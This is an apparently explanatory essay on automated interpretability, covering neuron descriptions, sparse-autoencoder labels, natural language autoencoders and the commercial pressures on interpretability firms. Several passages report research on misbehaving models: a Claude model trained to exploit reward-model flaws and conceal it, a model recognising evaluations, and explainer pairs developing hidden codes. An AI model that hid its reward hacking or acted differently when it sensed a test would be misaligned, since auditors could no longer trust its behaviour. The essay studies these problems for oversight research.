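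Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron got two descriptions, one for each sign. The excerpts that produce one neuron's most negative activations mention Portland, Puget Sound and Kent, Washington. The excerpts that produce its most positive activations mention the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and one contains a timestamp in US Eastern time. An explainer given only the positive excerpts would miss the places mentioned in the negative ones.

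The pipeline had three steps:

1. Collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly in each direction, from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text.
2. Show the explainer 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a description. Repeat this with different excerpts until there are 25 candidates for each direction.
3. Have the scorer predict activations on new excerpts from each candidate, and keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

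Here are five candidates for one neuron in the last layer, slightly shortened:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
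| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The pattern was easy to miss because the neuron's top excerpts were in English, Italian and Russian. With only one attempt, the explainer would probably have produced a nearly useless label. But extra candidates helped less and less, and the average best score followed a power law in the number of candidates.

Scoring this many candidates with a large prompted model would have been too slow, so the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token at once. The training data had to include descriptions, but the team didn't yet know which ones were accurate, so it first trained a scorer on randomly chosen candidates. It then used that scorer to rank new candidates and trained the final scorer on the highest-ranked ones.

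The team also used the winning descriptions to train better explainers, a process called distillation. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidates for each side of 2,000 neurons, and the team fine-tuned it on the best ones. The original GPT-4o mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned version's results from 50. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the winning descriptions for another 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. The published descriptions come from GPT-4o mini because the team could generate them more efficiently through OpenAI's API than on its own GPUs.

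### Comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions of 100 random neurons with those of a human expert. They chose the highest scorer of four experts who had tried the task, a co-author of the study. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could see the scores and revise. On new excerpts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55.

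The explainer had 25 attempts to the expert's three, and the scorer was trained on descriptions by a similar explainer, which might have biased it toward that style. The team repeated the test using Llama 3.1 70B with OpenAI's prompt as the scorer. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons instead of 75. This is good evidence that the pipeline matches a human expert on this test. But a gap of a few hundredths may mean little to a reader. For a neuron about reinforcement learning, both descriptions named that subject and listed typical terms, yet the automated one scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74.

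The absolute scores are weaker evidence of how well anyone understands the neurons. The test used 20 top-activating excerpts and only five random ones, a mix that makes high scores even easier to get than OpenAI's did. Correlation on such a mix is one of the scores that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. Choi and colleagues also warned that a fine-tuned scorer might learn links between descriptions and activations that people can't follow, which is the steganography problem again.

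Writing the candidates cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, a total of about $0.046 per neuron for 50 candidates, 25 for each side. At 3.6 minutes per description, the expert would have needed about 27,500 hours to describe one side of every neuron. Transluce still spent over a hundred times as much per published description as EleutherAI's estimate of $200 per million labels. That estimate covered a single attempt at each label, without scoring.

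### Using the descriptions to correct an answer

Transluce built the neuron descriptions into Monitor, an interface for investigating why Llama gave a particular answer. The descriptions let users search for active neurons by meaning instead of seeing only thousands of numbered neurons. Users can also see the neurons grouped into clusters and strengthen or suppress a whole cluster.

In a comment on the letter from Transluce's founders, one reader who had been trying for a while to debug letter counting with sparse autoencoders described using Monitor to fix a counting error. Llama had answered "zero" when asked how many rs are in "berry". Monitor showed active clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which suggested that the model was treating "rs" as the abbreviation for rupees. The reader suppressed those neurons, and Llama correctly answered two.

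Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the descriptions alone. But it covers only one question, and the reader didn't report suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons. If suppressing those had also changed the answer from zero to two, the rupee explanation would be much less convincing.

Monitor also exposed weaknesses in the descriptions. Choi and colleagues noticed that the behavior they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, while the descriptions were based on the strongest ones. Users who wanted to steer the model also needed to know when a neuron was irrelevant. For example, some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The tool that grouped neurons also sometimes failed to find informative clusters.

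### Goodfire's labeled dictionary for Llama 3

Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam founded Goodfire in 2024. McGrath had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, and Ho and Balsam came from a recruiting startup. In August 2024, Goodfire announced $7 million in seed funding and said it would help developers understand and edit their models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

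Goodfire's first research preview, in September 2024, was a chat interface for Llama 3 8B with a labeled dictionary behind it. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the company trained the dictionary on the model's layer 19 activations in chatbot conversations. A dictionary trained on ordinary web text worked less well for steering, perhaps because many features that affect a chatbot's style are active on the special tokens that structure a conversation.

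Claude labeled each feature using examples from across its range of activation. A language model then tested each label by using it to pick between a text that activates the feature and one that doesn't. A harder version offered one correct text and three distractors, to check whether the label distinguished its feature from others with similar labels. Goodfire reported that the labels passed this test even for similar features.

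The labels often failed for the most influential features. Many of these features are active on punctuation or special tokens but store information about the context, and Claude described the tokens instead of that information. For example, if a feature is active on a line break and makes the next paragraph more formal, Claude might label it "line breaks", which wouldn't help a user who wanted a more casual answer. Goodfire suggested that an agent could write better labels by amplifying or removing a feature and observing the effect.

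When used for steering, some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Amplifying one feature was usually enough to add a behavior, but preventing a behavior often meant suppressing several near-duplicates. Goodfire hid many features it considered harmful, though safety researchers could ask for access.

### Commercial funding and public tools

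In April 2025 Goodfire raised another $50 million from investors that now included Anthropic. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* describes Goodfire's product at the time, Ember, as a platform that gives users direct, programmable access to a model's internals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable.

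Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing its total over three rounds to $207 million. By then the company had broader aims. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* presents a "model design environment" for monitoring models, shaping their training and extracting scientific knowledge from them, and lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute as partners. The company also says it halved a language model's hallucinations and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

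Transluce is a nonprofit, so it can't sell shares to fund its work. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it says it is building "the public tech stack" for understanding and overseeing AI systems. Its neuron descriptions and the weights of its explainer are public, so other people can test them or keep using them if Transluce changes direction. Goodfire retired its Llama demo and API in February 2026, so researchers whose experiments depended on that API can no longer repeat them in the same way.

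Both organizations made automated interpretability usable by more people. OpenAI and Neuronpedia had already put explanations online, but Transluce's Monitor and Goodfire's preview let people act on them while chatting with a model. Transluce's small explainer let groups with a few GPUs describe neurons without paying for a commercial model. Goodfire's work in biology extended the methods beyond language models and produced results that laboratory experiments could test.

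### OpenAI's offer, and how the talks ended

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer. At the time, OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to a second Information article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

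The talks ended without an acquisition. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the reporting, says that an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for over $5 billion or working together in some other way. That price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and served several AI developers as customers.

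On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Goodfire, Transluce, METR and Apollo Research. Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI, where they are to analyze the internals of models during training and look for unwanted behavior. Transluce is to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, which included independent assessments of its safety controls.

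### Selling the tool and reporting that it works

Like any software company, Goodfire has a financial interest in reporting that its methods work. That interest is harder to correct for in interpretability because nobody knows the right explanation of a real neuron. A customer can measure whether a model hallucinates less without trusting the labels. But if the product is the explanation, the customer has to rely on a score, and the company may have chosen both the score and the examples.

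Goodfire's neuron research met a mixed reception in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but in some ways overstated, and quoted OpenAI employees who described it as a possible landmark in the history of science. Interpretability researchers were more reserved. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire may not have influenced its employees' praise, but independent replication would be better evidence than praise from a potential buyer.

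The agreement with OpenAI adds to the problem by making OpenAI a customer of Goodfire. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the terms of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Goodfire says it will publish some findings as the work progresses, which would help if it also published failures.

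Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Ho, acknowledges that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behavior researchers will be able to explain, but it doesn't discuss the conflict of interest. The company's 2024 account of its Llama labels also openly described where the labels failed. Such admissions make Goodfire's claims more credible, but they don't replace tests by people with no stake in the result. Selling to several developers makes the company less dependent on any one of them, but it still has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing each of them.

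Transluce tries to address the problem by being open, which works better for its public database than for its work at OpenAI. As a nonprofit, it has no shareholders to please, but it still needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model. According to Mother Jones, Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

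### Oxford's agenda: can an expert catch the mistake?

In January 2026, Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* set out an academic research program at the University of Oxford. Its eight research questions cover the steps from a user's question about a model to a permanent, tested correction. For example, a doctor might ask why a model suggested iron deficiency and learn that it had relied on what is common in the patient's age group. If the patient belonged to a group for which that assumption fails, the doctor could say so. An agent would then find the responsible components, compare ways to edit them, apply the least harmful edit and check for side effects.

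Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong. Transluce's newer Predictive Concept Decoders are instead trained for prediction. One network reduces a model's activations to 16 concepts, and another predicts the model's behavior from those concepts alone. Barez argues that a system trained this way might produce explanations that sound right but don't help anyone catch errors. He considers the two approaches complementary and suggests that such a decoder could write the initial explanations in his own system.

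The agenda describes planned work, and one of its examples shows why permanent corrections could be risky. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation shows that features for air travel and jet lag were inactive, and the agenda treats jet lag as the more likely diagnosis. But a doctor would also have to consider a blood clot in the lungs, which is dangerous and more likely after a long flight. Learning that the air travel features were inactive could help the doctor think of a clot, but steering the model toward jet lag could make its next diagnosis worse.

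## Natural language autoencoders, 2026: a model trained to put activations into words

Most earlier methods give each neuron or feature a fixed label. Someone trying to understand why a model gave one strange answer then has to read dozens of labels at every token and guess how they fit together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead generates a new text for the whole activation vector at one token of one input.

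### Earlier models that read activations

SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, need no training. A researcher takes an activation vector from one run of a model and inserts it into another run, in place of a word in a prompt that asks what the word means. For LatentQA, also from 2024, Pan and others took activations from conversations shaped by an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and fine-tuned a model to answer questions about the conversation from the activations alone. Activation oracles (2025) are trained on a wider mix of such tasks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the subject model that receives a question together with the subject model's activations.

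Training an oracle requires correct answers, so researchers can only use activations whose content they can establish another way. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes in the wording of a question changed the scores by about 10%. For a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness as important problems, and their improved training made oracles only marginally more capable. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle that read the tokens just before an answer could barely predict whether the answer would be A or B (an AUC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5).

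Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. They fine-tuned several explainers to turn feature directions from Llama 3.1 8B into Neuronpedia's labels for those features. They then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activation vectors, which the explainers had not seen in training:

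| Explainer | Agreement with labels of new features | Simulation score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model) | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| SelfIE, without training | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The subject model clearly beat Qwen3 on both tests, and on whole activations it also beat the 70B Llama model, which is almost nine times its size. But Llama 3 8B, a different model, did just as well as the subject model, so the advantage probably comes from having similar activation vectors. The 70B model scored only 0.13 on whole activations before Li and colleagues trained a map between its vectors and the subject model's.

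### From a vector to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published NLAs in May 2026. An NLA consists of two fine-tuned copies of the subject model:

1. The verbalizer, which is the explainer, gets a fixed prompt in which an activation vector takes the place of one token. It writes four or five short passages about the vector.
2. The reconstructor, which is the scorer, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages and outputs a vector.

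Because the score comes from the activation itself, training needs no correct answers written in advance. It minimizes the average squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the text that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. To make the error easier to read, the team converts it to the fraction of variance explained:

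FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always answering with the average gives 0.

Suppose the activation at "January" in "The lake froze in January." is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the average activation is (0.3, 0.5, 0.3), which is a squared distance of 0.27 away. All values are invented:

| Text | Reconstruction | Squared error | FVE for this vector |
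|---|---|---|---|
| A weather report about a frozen lake, with the month just given | (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| A sentence in English | (0.3, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| A recipe for a frozen dessert | (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.57 | −1.11 |

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it outputs words, and the training program can't calculate how to adjust a word slightly. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same vector, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that led to the smallest reconstruction errors, which in this example means the weather report.

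Training from plain copies of the subject model was unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the text up to each activation and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. This warm start brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's earlier wording helps keep the texts readable. The team acknowledges that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases.

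The method takes a lot of compute to train and run. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The trained verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

### Case studies from audits of Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether the texts became more informative during training, using five tasks where they had reason to expect certain information in the activation. Scores improved for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the Opus verbalizer went from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores measure improvement during training but don't show that an NLA finds anything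 a careful reader would miss.

The case studies are better evidence of that. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. That prediction could easily have been wrong, but they later found such data without using the NLA.

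In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output, supported this.

The researchers also used edited texts to change the model's behavior. Opus was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The intervention had three steps:

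1. Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words.
2. Reconstruct a vector from each version and subtract the original from the edited one.
3. Add the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

Opus then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some completions were garbled. The difference vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, the edit didn't name the new output. The prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA texts produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. However, the researchers could not reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

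They read the second experiment as evidence that the text captures a belief of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the added vector has the same effect as a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In this reading, the state influences the choice but could represent the instructions instead of a belief.

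The same disagreement applies to evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model has recognized a test. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Counting a transcript because of a single text inflates these rates. A grader that wrongly flagged one text in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). But the real conversations went through the same procedure, so the difference between them and the tests is still meaningful.

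Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. I think the results support using NLAs to compare how test-like different prompts are, but they don't settle what the model believes.

### The auditing game

Anthropic also measured how much NLAs help an auditing agent. The agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviors.

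Without access to the training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder. A typical winning agent asked for a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found texts that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA's own training texts didn't include the invented study.

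This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of the runs with an NLA still failed. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual behaviors. When agents could search only the early training data, they usually found the invented study quickly, and the NLA made no difference.

The result also depended on the layer. The researchers used one in which earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Texts from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned the specific biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the invented study, and some of its texts might have come from that knowledge instead of the activation. Such texts would still help an auditor, but they would be less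 reliable as descriptions of a particular activation.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a bad text

The formula for L doesn't require a text to be readable or true. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, a form of steganography. The verbalizer could also copy out the input, which would help the reconstructor but give an auditor no new information. In early runs without a warm start, some texts became garbled while the FVE rose.

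To test whether the texts contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their order and translated them into French. If the reconstructor had relied on such a code, these changes should have disrupted it, but the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. Some of the texts quoted the input, but most didn't.

Invented details are the more common problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe an excerpt announcing a Korean language program that offers Cornell gift cards as a prize. The NLA text correctly mentioned a university event about Korean, but it also named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, which do not appear in the excerpt.

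Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about specific details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighboring tokens. Removing a true claim also worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. The researchers therefore read the texts for recurring themes and try to confirm important findings with other methods. They could check only claims about the input, because claims about the model's reasoning, which auditors most want to rely on, have no original text to check against.

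Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. For example, "the man drinking champagne" can identify the right guest at a party even if his glass contains cider. In the earlier example, a text about "frozen Lake Erie" might produce the same reconstruction as one about "a frozen lake", in which case training would not favor the true version.

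*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His model's texts were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

### Which claims matter to the reconstructor

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the texts of a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. For each claim c in a text z, he changed only that claim to a false alternative and measured the drop in reconstruction quality r:

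grounding(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims caused a drop above the main threshold. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were masked, so the reconstructor seems to rely on a text's general topic and hardly at all on its details.

The 2% is a lower bound. In a control using a topic known to be in the activation, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it misses other claims as often, the true share is nearer 7%. Most of the missing details also seem to be absent from the activation, since they were hard to recover with linear probes too. A verbalizer can still make up a name when the activation doesn't contain one.

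Dingeto found private codes only in small artificial setups. He generated stories from a template so that he knew every fact in them, and trained verbalizers and reconstructors on a model of these stories. In a private code, the verbalizer might write "the key is red" whenever a story takes place at night. The statement may be false, but the reconstructor can learn that it means night. Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of standard training. When he substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

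His remedy is to train the subject model itself so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. New verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time in the artificial setups, but less than half the time on Pythia 160M, a small pretrained model. Someone must also choose the facts in advance, so the approach loses much of an NLA's ability to reveal the unexpected.

### What longer training improves

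Outside tests of what NLAs can reveal have had mixed results. In June 2026, Hu and Greenblatt's *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested whether the texts contain the intermediate steps when a model solves a math problem without writing them down. Their answer for openly available NLAs was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success with models that other researchers had trained to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Training the NLA on such differences improved the results on models not included in that training.

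Bazzani and Mossing's study is less independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and is an author of the original paper, but it gives the clearest evidence about reconstruction as a training goal. They trained NLAs for Qwen3 8B and tested them throughout training. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts revealed less about how the model solved math problems and when a book was written, so the version with the lowest error was less useful for these purposes than an earlier one.

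They also tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking each text against the input and likely continuations. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims, but mainly by making the texts vague. For example, the texts described the Korean announcement as an "academic event or presentation" at a "likely university setting". Adding the reward for only the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness. But this reward gives no credit for claims about the model's internal state, because the judge can't check them.

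Bazzani and Mossing's tests also show that the results depend on which model does the reading. Qwen3 could judge a writer's age, native language or historical period better from NLA texts than from the writing itself, but Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3 when it read the writing directly. An NLA can reveal information that the subject model fails to report, but a stronger model may be able to get the same information from the input.

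In one test, the task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and others in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. The activation may not contain that information. An auditor can find out whether a hint mattered by removing it and running the model again.

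### SAEVerbalizer and reading raw weights

In August 2026, Meng and colleagues again used a trained explainer to write permanent labels for features. Their SAEVerbalizer adds a feature's direction to the activations in a middle layer of a Gemma 3 model while the model reads a request for an explanation. They fine-tuned only the later layers, so the direction still has its original meaning when it reaches them.

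Larger models did much better. When each model had 12,000 training labels, explanations of new early-layer features agreed with Neuronpedia for 20% of features in the 1-billion-parameter model, 33% in the 4-billion one and 48% in the 27-billion one. For the deepest layers tested, the figures were 4%, 11% and 25%. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, which leave out the effects of late-layer features.

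Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once and got an explanation that combined both meanings. The largest explainer could label features from the smaller models by using a simple map between the two models' activations.

In November 2026, Willison (2026) described *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab found that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify a network from a text listing of its weights, without using its activations. Willison repeated one example on his laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B. Writing the weights as text limits the network's size. If each number takes five tokens, a million-token prompt can hold 200,000 weights, while GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion. The result is therefore evidence about networks small enough to write out, and reading a language model's weights this way would be a very different task.

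## Goodfire's neuron audits, 2026: explaining neurons again

OpenAI's low scores in 2023 helped convince many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain. On October 15, 2026, Cammarata, who had started that OpenAI project, published an essay arguing that the field, himself included, had given up on neurons too early. He had co-authored some of the papers that made the case against them. He calls the essay's main claim a working hypothesis. A companion paper with measurements followed on November 10.

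Other researchers had already returned to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Roughly, this means that accounting for a model's output takes no more neurons than features. They used the finding to trace circuits directly on neurons, where a circuit is a group of connected units that produces an output. Sarah Schwettmann, a co-author, had worked on Transluce's neuron descriptions. But a short list of the neurons behind an output is only useful if someone can tell what those neurons do.

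### The cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector

The neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others had presented it as a textbook example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata now says it detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows toward the chin, and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times reports that it doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

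Anyone can find something that a set of pictures has in common, so the extra cases matter more than the cats and cars. For example, "V shapes" gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table, which "cats and cars" does not. On October 30 Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. It is still unclear how much of the neuron's behavior the V shape explains. If a plain drawing of a V activates the neuron much less than an equally pointed cat's face, "V shapes" is too broad, just as "the word stop" was too broad for the neuron that responds to "don't stop".

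The old explanation may have lasted so long because people describe pictures by naming the objects in them. In extracts quoted by thezvi, Cammarata recommends asking how to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. He counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Network Dissection could not have labeled these correctly, because Broden's list of concepts includes no poses.

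Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, the original example of superposition. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Suppose a car activates dog neurons A, B and C, while any one dog activates at most two of them. A later neuron could recover "car" by responding only when all three are active. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses the combination this way, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This undermines the example, but it is weaker evidence about networks in general, since such a circuit would be hard to find by hand even if it were common.

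He has better evidence from retraining the network. When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look even worse. He reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable when the network is retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers had developed to help deep layers learn.

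He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron, the smallest versions should have many such neurons. According to Cammarata, their neurons covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each kind. This tests the shortage explanation directly, but whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" is still a judgment, and a very broad concept can be hard to tell apart from a mixture of unrelated ones.

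### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains neurons that seem to have several meanings as the result of recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already responds to one thing begins responding to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic, but its training history shows that "diy" connects them.

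The idea comes from a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons grow during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original, messier architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He reports that they also grew into reasonable neighboring concepts.

Superposition and recursive generalization imply different things about which meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, a researcher who knew that a neuron responds to "frost" could infer almost nothing about its other meanings, and "mortgage" would be as likely as any other. Under recursive generalization, the other meanings should be things like "frostbite" or "defrost".

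Some neurons look like arbitrary mixtures only because the researcher can't read the input. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly activated on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on strings in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits ("price" becomes "cHJpY2U="). Someone who only skimmed the top-activating examples would have counted three meanings. As thezvi quotes him, Cammarata expected that he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali fitted the same pattern once translated.

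Recursive generalization can explain too much if the chain of offshoots has no limit. A neuron could go in small steps from cold weather to ice, then to iced coffee, and then to Starbucks, and end up responding to both cold weather and Starbucks. Researchers can test the hypothesis only by following the neuron through training or by predicting a new offshoot before they look for it.

Some older evidence is also hard to reconcile with this account. Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023 had a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. With only 512 neurons, that model should have had neurons for broad concepts, but it is hard to think of one that covers all four. Poor training or a missed pattern could be the reason. Cammarata lists both as common causes of apparent polysemanticity, but he would have to show that one of them applies to this neuron.

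### One main job per pole

Neurons in Qwen language models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations. Head Topics defines a neuron's poles as these two ends of its activity. They exist because each neuron multiplies two numbers, called the gate g and the up value u, both computed from the residual stream:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings very negative ones close to zero. The values here are invented:

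| Gate g | Up value u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 |
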